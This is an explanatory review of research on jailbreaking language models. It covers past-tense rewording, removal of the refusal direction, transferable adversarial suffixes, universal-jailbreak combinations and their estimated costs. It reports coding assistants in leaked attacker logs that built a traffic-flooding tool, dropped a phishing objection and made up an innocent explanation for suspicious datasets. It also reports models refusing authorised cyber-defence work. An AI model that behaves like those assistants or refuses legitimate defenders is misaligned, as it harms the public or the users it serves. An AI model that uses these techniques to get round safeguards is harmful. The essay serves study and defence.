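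The most favourable independent result comes from FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). It tested 1,500 combinations of mostly public jailbreaking techniques on leading models in June and July 2026, and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 or the two OpenAI models tested. An experienced attacker had put together 500 of the combinations, of which 385 were universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 231 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

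This is good evidence that Anthropic's products resist attacks that are easy to find. It is weaker evidence about the classifiers in particular, because Timm and colleagues tested each product as a whole and could not separate the effect of the filters from that of the refusal training. They also left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, the kind that broke most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested. Their automatic grading missed about 24% of the answers that people judged to be successful jailbreaks, and 33% in biology. Because a jailbreak had to work on 75% of requests to count as universal, these misses could have hidden one that met the threshold.

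Before releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that the US government, the UK institute and other outside testers had spent thousands of hours on the model and its sister model without finding a universal jailbreak, Quartz reported. Such tests depend on the developer's cooperation. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported later that month that Anthropic had declined a second time. Outsiders can still test a released model through its public interface, as FAR.AI did.

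## Refusal training and the past-tense experiment

Filters such as Anthropic's cover only a few subjects, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. In those cases, the model's refusal training is the only defence against a harmful request. In 2024, two researchers found that putting a request in the past tense often got past this training. Tests on leading models from late 2025 found much the same weakness, and researchers still don't fully agree on the cause.

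### How a model learns to refuse

A developer usually starts with examples. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, used 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 4,700 harmless prompts paired with helpful answers. They took 200 of the harmless prompts from XSTest, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything containing an alarming word. For a harmful prompt x and a refusal y, training lowers the penalty

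$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where p is the probability the model gives to each token of the refusal, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If the model gives the first token a probability of 1%, that token adds 4.6 to the penalty. At 90% it adds only 0.1.

Many developers then use preference training. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give the better answer a higher score r. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

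$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A refusal that scores two points more than a harmful answer should therefore win 88% of comparisons. The developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores. Raters also mark down needless refusals, so this training teaches the model both to help and to decline.

Neither method gives the model the developer's intended rule. Suppose all the training examples about theft resemble "How do I steal my neighbour's gooseberries?" The developer wants the model to refuse whenever the answer would help a thief, but a model that refuses only when someone asks how to steal gooseberries now would also get every example right. The two rules give different results when a user asks how people stole gooseberries in the 2010s. No developer can include every wording, so refusal training depends on the model generalising correctly from a few.

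### A hundred requests, rewritten as history

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested this kind of change in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They took 100 harmful requests covering ten kinds of harm and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword each one 20 times as a question about the past. A request counted as answered if at least one of the 20 replies was harmful. GPT-4 was the main judge, and Llama 3 70B was used as a second judge.

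| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Past tense, Llama 3 as judge | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |
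| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

R2D2 is a research model trained to resist one kind of automatically generated attack. That training evidently did little against a plain question about the past.

The 20 tries account for part of the rise. GPT-4o answered 57% of the requests after a single past-tense rewording, so the fairest comparison is between 1% and 57%. If every request had the same 57% chance of being answered on each try, 20 tries would have got answers to practically all of them. Only 88% were answered, so some requests were much more resistant than others. The rewording nearly always worked for hacking and fraud, but less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests on these last three subjects contain telltale words in any tense.

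The measured success rate also depends on the judge. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, switching from GPT-4 to Llama 3 as the judge cuts it by more than half. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested the past-tense study's grading method on 330 answers that people had labelled. Only 40% of the answers the method marked as successful jailbreaks fully answered the harmful question. The method probably did better than this in 2024, because Huang and colleagues ran it with the smaller GPT-4o mini and had removed the easy cases, in which the model plainly refused. Still, the past-tense figures in the table are probably too high, though a rise from 1% to 65%, the stricter judge's figure for GPT-4o, would still be serious.

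OpenAI's o1 models, which were new at the time, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI had trained that reasoning on its usage policies. In the successful attacks, the summary of the reasoning often included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model answered anyway because the question was historical. The answers tended to be vaguer than those from the other models, with general information instead of the specific instructions an attacker would want. OpenAI had also put a prompt filter in front of o1. The filter blocked 78% of the direct requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones, much as the guard models in Karne's study caught fewer requests when the wording was softer.

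### Adding the missing examples

If the model had simply never seen refusals of past-tense requests, showing it some should help. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They added from about 900 to 19,000 ordinary conversations to the training data so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. They also measured over-refusal on 100 harmless requests about similar subjects.

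| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A few hundred examples stopped the attack, but they also led the model to refuse many harmless requests. With the 5% mix, it blocked every past-tense request and refused more than a fifth of the harmless ones. The 2% mix was a better compromise. With it, the model did better on both measures than Llama 3 8B, which answered 27% of past-tense requests and refused 19% of harmless ones. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think more data would improve the trade-off further.

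The past-tense experiment didn't separately measure whether the retrained model would still answer genuine history questions. The model might well have learned to refuse questions about the past on certain subjects, such as a student's question about how the Gunpowder Plot worked. Karne's guard similarly flagged indirect wording until it was also trained on harmless examples of it.

### The past tense on newer models

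All these models date from 2024 or earlier. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) published *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. The two companies had tested each other's models with some outside filters relaxed. OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each reworded in about 20 ways. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of the attacks but were most vulnerable to questions reworded into the past tense. This rewording worked much more consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 mostly resisted it.

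OpenAI gave no separate success rate for the past tense. Its examples show how hard these answers are to grade. In one, the Claude models explained which tactics had promoted racism, listing segregation laws, propaganda and biased textbooks, all of which a school history book would cover. In another, OpenAI's o4-mini described in practical detail how restaurants had deceived health inspectors, which is much closer to the help originally requested.

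Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three leading models from a later generation in December 2025. They wrote 60 requests about crimes and deceptions familiar in Nigeria and worded each one four ways in both English and Hausa. Another model graded the 1,440 answers. The table shows the share of English requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Model | Present tense | Past tense | Future tense |
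|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 83% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 92% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 85% | 43% |

The requests were different from those used in 2024, which may be why these rates look worse. Some were about fairly mild wrongs, such as cheating in exams or tampering with electricity meters, and the models often answered them even when they were phrased in the present tense. The table is therefore weak evidence of whether these models would explain how to make a bomb, but it does show that changing the tense still had a large effect, apparently without the 20 tries. The automatic grades agreed with human ones on 87% of a sample of 270 answers, and most of the errors were harmful answers that the grader had missed.

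Newer models have since replaced all three, and they may be harder to jailbreak. Huang and colleagues tested 11 jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fell with each generation. Changing the verbs seems to matter less than making the request sound historical. *PAST2HARM* (2026), a study of image generators, found that mechanically swapping verbs was much less effective than having a language model rewrite the whole request.

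### Two ways for safety training to fail

The best-known account of these failures predates the past-tense study. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that safety training fails for two reasons, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. An attacker can add an instruction that looks harmless, such as one about how the answer should begin, and following it makes the model less likely to refuse. Stating a respectable purpose for the request may work similarly, by giving the model a reason to help. This fits Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's finding that such purposes were far more effective against leading models than disguised spellings.

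Mismatched generalisation means a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. Pretraining covers an enormous range of text, so the model can understand a request in almost any form. Refusal training covers far fewer examples, and the model may not connect a request in an unusual form with them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes this as overfitting, or learning the particular examples too closely.

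The retraining experiment supports mismatched generalisation, since the model lacked past-tense refusals and adding them closed the gap. But unfamiliar wording can't be the full explanation. If it were, the future tense should work about as well as the past, unless refusal training happens to include more requests about the future. In 2024, the future tense worked less well than the past on every model. In Said and Sani's test, it worked less well than even the present tense, with models giving unsafe answers to 43% of future-tense requests and 60% of present-tense ones across both languages.

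Said and Sani conclude that the models treat questions about the past as harmless. This is a sensible rule of thumb, because most people who ask how something happened are students or curious readers, but it fails when the method they ask about still works. A model that had learned the developer's intended rule would base its refusals on whether the answer is still useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

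Andriushchenko and Flammarion also wondered why refusals carry over to other languages but not to another tense. They suggest that a model represents the same idea similarly in English and French but has to represent past and present differently. This is only a hypothesis, and refusals don't always carry over between languages. GPT-5.1 gave safe answers to 45% of the English requests in Said and Sani's test but only 31% of the Hausa ones. The other two models were slightly safer in Hausa.

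### The first few words of the answer

Another explanation looks at where in the answer refusal training has its effect. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) that it mainly changes the first few tokens. The difference between a trained model and the original can be measured at each token with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

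$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the two models assign to v as the next token. The divergence is zero if these probabilities are the same for every v. In models with ordinary safety training, it is large at the start of the answer and small after that.

Qi and colleagues also took a model without safety training and made it more likely to begin with a refusal. This made it about as safe as a safety-trained one. After a model has written "I can't help with that", it naturally continues to refuse, but little in its training makes it stop once it has begun to answer.

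This helps explain why a model that has written the opening of a historical answer may go on to give practical details. It doesn't explain why the past tense prevents the refusal, so it complements Wei and colleagues' account.

A possible remedy is to have the model decide whether to answer before it starts answering. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the request and then a decision that determines what comes next. The effect of the training spreads over the whole assessment and peaks around the decision. This makes it harder to bypass the refusal by manipulating the first few words, but the defence still depends on a correct assessment. The o1 models also reasoned before they answered, and many of them concluded that a historical question was fine to answer.

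### One direction or several

Researchers have also looked for refusal in the model's activations. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction largely controls it. The method resembles the one Karne used to find the harm direction, but as Coalson and Hong describe it, it compares harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmless prompts that it answers. Adding the resulting direction r to the activations for a harmless prompt makes the model refuse it. Removing r from the activations h for a harmful prompt makes the model answer:

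$$h' = h - \frac{\langle h, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\, r$$

The fraction measures how much of r is present in h. If h were only two numbers, (3, 4), and r were (1, 0), the fraction would be 3 and the result would be (0, 4). The part of h at right angles to the refusal direction is unchanged, so the model keeps its other abilities.

The same kind of direction exists in models with different designs. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) compared transformers, the design behind most language models, with models that process text in other ways. They rotated one model's activations to line up with another's and used this alignment to transfer the refusal direction. Removing the transferred direction made the second model answer harmful requests, while removing a random direction had far less effect. The result was clearest between a transformer and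 a model called Falcon-Mamba and weaker for some other designs.

Later studies found that several directions contribute to refusal. Yet when Coalson and Hong removed a single direction from each of four models, attack success rose sharply in all of them, so the remaining directions evidently weren't enough to produce a refusal by themselves. Six kinds of jailbreak with very different prompts also weakened the main direction, by up to 83%.

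### Training spare refusals

Engineers would call such a system fail-open, like an electronic lock that opens when the power goes out. Coalson and Hong want refusal to be fail-closed, so that the model still refuses when part of the refusal mechanism stops working.

Their method makes the model learn spare ways of refusing. They find a direction whose removal stops the refusals, remove it, and train the model until it refuses without it. Then they find the direction the model has started using instead, remove both, and train again. After k rounds, the activations during training on harmful prompts are

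$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

where the columns of $Q_k$ are k perpendicular directions of length one that together cover all the directions found so far. On harmless prompts nothing is removed, and a penalty keeps the model's answers close to the original ones. The finished model runs normally, with all its refusal directions available.

Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, 90% to 97% lower than for the same models without the defence. Retraining about 5% of the parameters worked as well as retraining all of them. The models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts on average, the best result among the defences that resisted attacks well. By contrast, another defence in the comparison cut the average attack success rate on Llama 2 7B from 14.2% to 2.2%, but also cut the share of safe XSTest prompts the model answered from 72% to 30%.

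At an answer rate of 88.5%, about one harmless prompt in nine still gets no proper answer, though some of those refusals were there before the training. The training data also included XSTest prompts, so part of the over-refusal test used a style of question the models had been trained on.

A more basic limit is that spare refusals help only if the model recognises the request as harmful. Karne found that softer wording weakened the harm signal inside Gemma, and a request the model doesn't recognise as harmful may not trigger any of the refusal directions. None of the six attacks put the request in the past tense, which would have been a good test of this. The method also can't protect an open-weight model from someone who trains the refusals away.

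### When defenders get refused

Refusal training can also generalise too far. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. Every prompt came from a defender with permission to do the work. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them overall: 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B. These refusals include vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional.

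The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other prompts. They refused most often on some of the most important work, including 43.8% of requests about strengthening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They refused no requests about reading logs.

Prompts with attack vocabulary were more likely to be refused, but they accounted for few of the refusals. The percentages imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained such words, and that around 250 of the 291 refusals were for prompts without them. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals, their keyword labels did little better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning did well. The models therefore seem to have learned to avoid requests close in meaning to hacking, rather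 than working like a blocklist. Defenders have to make such requests as part of their work.

Saying that the work was authorised didn't reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned permission or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues rewrote these prompts without the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim, rather than riskier tasks, caused most of the difference. Attackers often pretend to have permission, so the models may have learned to treat the claim as suspicious. The paper also reports a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both attack vocabulary and a claim of permission, but this figure appears to rest on only about ten prompts.

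### What attackers typed

Attackers make the same claims, and records of their attempts became public in August 2026. Talos, Cisco's security research group, had collected logs of the prompts that attackers gave to AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The attackers had accidentally left the logs exposed online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

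Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* reports that most of the time a user claimed to be allowed to do something and the model complied. Users said they owned the equipment, or that the work was part of a security contest or a programme that pays people for finding flaws. Some stored a general claim of permission in the tool's memory, so it applied to every later session. The researchers found no sophisticated encodings or elaborate jailbreaks.

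One user asked for software that could flood a network with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model built the basic tool and began to object only later, when the user seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Another user was sending bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model warned that the messages were close to phishing, then dropped the objection when the user said the addresses belonged to former customers. The names of the datasets suggested otherwise, but the model made up an innocent explanation for them.

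Users did not get past every refusal. In several cases a model asked for written permission or a link to an official testing programme before it would continue. The model was inconsistent, though. It refused to run one attack against a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations it accepted a short claim that the user owned the server. One user who met a firm refusal switched to a model without safeguards, which complied with the request.

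The Talos report doesn't count how many requests the models refused, so it can't show how often a claim of permission works. The logs also come only from attackers careless enough to expose them, and more careful attackers may use different methods. The researchers couldn't tell whether some users' work was legitimate.

The logs seem to contradict Campbell and colleagues, who found that claims of permission made refusals more likely. But even in their study, the models helped with 78% of the prompts that made such a claim. A modest rise in refusals inconveniences honest defenders and does little to stop attackers, who can try again with a different story. Neither group can prove they have permission by claiming it in a prompt, which is one reason for the access controls that Glukhov and colleagues recommend.

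## Transfer between models: the 2023 suffix study and a 2026 test of four models

One attacker in the Talos logs responded to a refusal by switching to a model without safeguards. An attacker who wants a particular model's help can instead develop a jailbreak on a different model and try it on the one that refused. If the jailbreak works there too, it has transferred. Transfer matters most for closed models, because attackers can't inspect their weights but can download an open-weight model and experiment on it without being monitored by a provider. A 2023 study suggested that jailbreaks transfer widely. Later work found that they often don't, and a test in July 2026 found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked reliably on two leading models but none that worked reliably on two others.

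### Text developed on open models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched automatically for suffixes, strings of partly meaningless text that make a model less likely to refuse a harmful request when added to the end of it. They ran the search on two small open-weight models, Vicuna and Guanaco, using 25 harmful requests. They then added the same suffixes to 388 new requests and sent these to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows the share of requests each model tried to answer.

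| What followed the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best suffix from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row made the study famous, but it counts a request as answered if any of four suffixes worked. PaLM 2, a Google model, was also given more chances to comply than the others. Its answers varied between tries, so Zou and colleagues took eight answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of them complied. PaLM 2's 66% therefore can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 46.9%.

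Even so, suffixes developed without any access to these models got past the refusal training of most of them, on requests that the search had never used. Success rates varied widely between models. The same four suffixes worked on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 2.1% of requests to Claude 2. No suffix worked best on every model. Including Guanaco in the search raised the rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it slightly on GPT-4.

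Zou and colleagues attribute the high rate on GPT-3.5 mainly to Vicuna's training on answers from ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. In effect, the search had used an imitation of the target model. They also noticed that Anthropic's chat website seemed to have a prompt filter, which may have protected Claude there. As the search went on, transfer to the closed models first improved and then got worse, which suggests that the suffixes had begun to exploit quirks of the models used in the search.

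### How universal were the suffixes?

Meade, Patel and Reddy tested such suffixes on 13 open models and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently between models. They reported this in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* in its 2024 version. Models whose refusal training used comparisons between answers were extremely hard to jailbreak this way, much harder than models trained only on examples.

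The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Zou and colleagues showed that a suffix can transfer to some models, especially when the attacker has several to choose from, while Meade and colleagues showed that an attacker can't rely on transfer. Preference training can't fully explain the failures, because suffixes also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, which had all been through it. Zou and colleagues developed the Llama 2 suffix on that model itself, and it worked on 84% of new requests.

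### Models that represent text alike

If imitation explains the result on GPT-3.5, jailbreaks should transfer best between similar models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models from three families. They applied 33 published jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model, about two million in all. They scored the answers with Souly and colleagues' method and used the average of the ten scores as the jailbreak's strength on that model.

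They measured similarity with 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusals wouldn't affect the result. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in one model, then did the same in the second model and compared the lists:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

Here $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models. If each model's list has 100 neighbours for a prompt and the two lists share 50, they contain 150 different prompts between them, so the similarity for that prompt is 50/150, or one third.

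The more alike two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

A correlation like this could arise because models from the same family share training data and refusal examples. Angell and colleagues therefore made models from different families more alike. In three pairs, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless questions, which made the two models' activations more similar. Attacks developed on the imitator then worked better on the original. The imitator had never seen the original's answers to harmful requests, so it could not have copied the original's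 refusals directly. This supports Zou and colleagues' guess about Vicuna.

Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, and that gaps in refusal training are only part of the problem. That fits Bosco and Srinivasan's finding that a refusal direction from one model can be lined up with another's. But Angell's experiment covered only three pairs of models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It is good evidence that similar representations help jailbreaks transfer, but weaker evidence that better refusal training couldn't stop them, because the models might also share gaps in that training.

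### Sixty-seven building blocks

The 2023 suffixes were single pieces of text, but many jailbreaks combine several techniques. Timm and colleagues, whose results for Anthropic's models appeared earlier, tested such combinations on the leading models of four companies in July 2026. They collected 67 building blocks from papers, code sites and online forums, and added a few of their own:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request
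- 21 additions, such as a persona or a false claim of authority
- 17 ways of changing the form of the text
- 6 follow-up messages, which the attacker sends after the model's first answer

Each combination has one core strategy, any number of additions, at most one change of form and an optional follow-up. Since each addition can be present or absent, the first two groups alone give

$$23 \times 2^{21} \approx 48 \text{ million}$$

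combinations. The full number is over 100 million, even without the ones that make no sense. Timm and colleagues chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced attacker put together another 500 based on what tends to work. The attacker had to use all the core strategies about equally and didn't tailor the combinations to any model or subject.

The test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half asked for technical information that is dangerous whatever the stated purpose, and outside experts had reviewed these. The other half made the harmful aim plain. Without a jailbreak, the models almost never helped. With ten tries at each request, xAI's Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered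 none.

Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues worked in stages. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. The survivors faced all 72, and a combination counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it succeeded on at least 54, or 75%. The first stage could have discarded a good jailbreak through bad luck, but for one that works exactly 75% of the time, the chance of three or fewer successes in eight is only

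$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}\binom{8}{k}\,0.75^{k}\,0.25^{8-k} \approx 2.7\%$$

### Two models with hundreds, two with none

The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Of 1,000 random combinations | Of 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

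Expertise made a big difference on the models where jailbreaks could be found. The expert's success rate was 12 times higher than the random search's for Grok and 26 times higher for Gemini. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, since the expert's combinations and the random ones did best in the same domains on each model. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, while most of the random ones worked in only one.

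Every model received the same 500 combinations, of which 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini. These counts add up to 616, so at least 116 combinations, or half of Gemini's, must have been universal for both models, though not necessarily in the same domain. None of them worked reliably on the other two models. Some individual building blocks raised the success rate on both weaker models in every domain, while others helped only in some cases.

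Biology was an exception to the poor results. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. The expert's combinations also produced none there for Grok 4.5, although they had produced ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Filtering is one likely reason. When Timm and colleagues sent the plain biology requests, the companies' systems blocked more than 80% of those sent to Grok 4.5 and nearly all sent to Gemini before the model began to answer. Gemini's system blocked none of the requests about explosives or cyberattacks.

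The automatic grader, which missed a third of the successful jailbreak answers in biology, may also have contributed. If it missed a third of every jailbreak's successful answers, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score only 67% and fail the test. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because those ten jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 passed under the same grader, but some others that should have passed probably failed.

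The two strongest models seem to have different kinds of protection. Anthropic's system blocked every plain request to Fable 5, in all five domains, before the model answered. OpenAI's system blocked most of the requests about biology and cyberattacks but at most 3% of those about chemistry, so most of the protection in chemistry must have come from the model itself or a later check. The test contained no harmless requests, so it doesn't show how many legitimate questions from chemists or security staff these systems would block.

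### The price of a universal jailbreak

The simplest estimate of a jailbreak's price is the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. For Grok 4.5 this gives $58. Since 63 of the 1,000 combinations were universal jailbreaks, the whole search cost about $3,650, or $3.65 per combination. For Gemini the price was $278, with one success in every 56 combinations, or about $5 per combination. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, on Grok a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks cost only $24. The price for a single domain can be lower than the overall price because the overall figure counts a jailbreak once even if it works in several domains.

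A real attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Ten working jailbreaks may also be small variations on one idea. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, tests the promising ones on 103, and stops at the first that passes:

$$\text{cost} = c\,\big[8 + s\,(103-8)\big]\cdot\frac{V}{W}\cdot R$$

Here c is the price of one attempt and s is the share of combinations that pass the first check. If s is 10%, the attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination on average. V is the number of combinations and W is the expected number that pass both checks, so the attacker has to go through roughly V/W combinations to find one that passes both.

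R is the correction for duplicates. Suppose two jailbreaks work equally well, each has three building blocks, and they share two of them. Together they use four different blocks, so their overlap is 2/4, or one half. For two equally good jailbreaks with overlap ρ, the correction is

$$R = 1 + \rho$$

which here makes the estimated cost 50% higher. With identical jailbreaks R is 2, which cancels the benefit of having the second one. The table shows the corrected estimates.

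| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

The correction probably doesn't belong in a price, because an attacker who tries combinations in random order is just as likely to find one of ten near-copies as one of ten different jailbreaks. It makes more sense as a measure of how many separate weaknesses the developer has to fix. It can also change the results considerably. For Grok, cyberattacks are the cheapest domain by the simple method, at $24, but with the correction they become the most expensive of the four domains in which anyone found a jailbreak.

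Where the search found nothing, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues used a standard statistical rule instead. If a share q of all combinations worked, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is

$$(1-q)^{1000}$$

This falls to 5% when q is about 0.3%, so we can be 95% confident that no more than about three combinations in 1,000 work. Replacing W with three gives the lower bound of about $14,200.

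That bound is the same for Fable 5 as for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it mainly reflects how much testing Timm and colleagues did, and a longer search that still found nothing would have raised it. The often-quoted gap between $58 and $14,200 also compares two different measures. If the search on Fable 5 cost the same $5,000 as the one on Gemini, the simple method would give a lower bound of about $1,700. By the corrected method, the bound is between 69 and 139 times Grok's costs outside biology. The order of the models is more reliable than any of the amounts because it stayed the same under all the settings Timm and colleagues used.

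These prices all exclude the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit and the risk of getting caught. The first stage of the random search alone sent 40,000 harmful requests to each model, which a provider watching for misuse ought to notice.

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. The excluded attacks include the automatic search Zou and colleagues used in 2023 and the UK AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore little evidence of how those models would perform against an attacker with the skill and money to adapt.

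### Results from the end of 2026

Other organisations have tested some of the models released since July. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons with Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% for chemical weapons with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan keeps its test requests private so that they don't end up in training data.

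These rates are for single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would succeed at least once 69% of the time at a rate of 5.7%, and 25% of the time at 1.4%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one attack on a request is more likely to resist the next. The figures also can't show whether Google's models have improved since July, because Gray Swan uses different attacks and doesn't require a jailbreak to be universal.

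None of these results show how often a model refuses reasonable questions. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on December 1, 2026, introduced an index that rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. The index combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether models still refuse under common attack techniques.

### The cheapest model that will do

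An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak to transfer if another model is good enough for the task and easier to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that safety across the industry therefore depends on the weakest of the leading models. In the simplest version of this argument, misuse is only as hard as jailbreaking the easiest model capable of the task. If Grok 4.5 is that model, making Fable 5 ten times harder to jailbreak doesn't make misuse any harder.

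The argument depends on how much the models differ in ability. Strong safeguards on the most capable model still matter for tasks that only it can do, at least until a less protected model catches up. They may also discourage people who don't know which model to try next, and each failed attempt gives the provider a chance to notice the misuse. But Timm and colleagues tested the most capable models of four leading companies and found two of them easy to jailbreak.

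Open-weight models give attackers more to choose from. In November, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tested a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI for their paper *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (2026). The model helped with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under an attack that used the same short text every time. Refusal training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, and the attack exploited this weakness, which Qi and colleagues had described in 2024.

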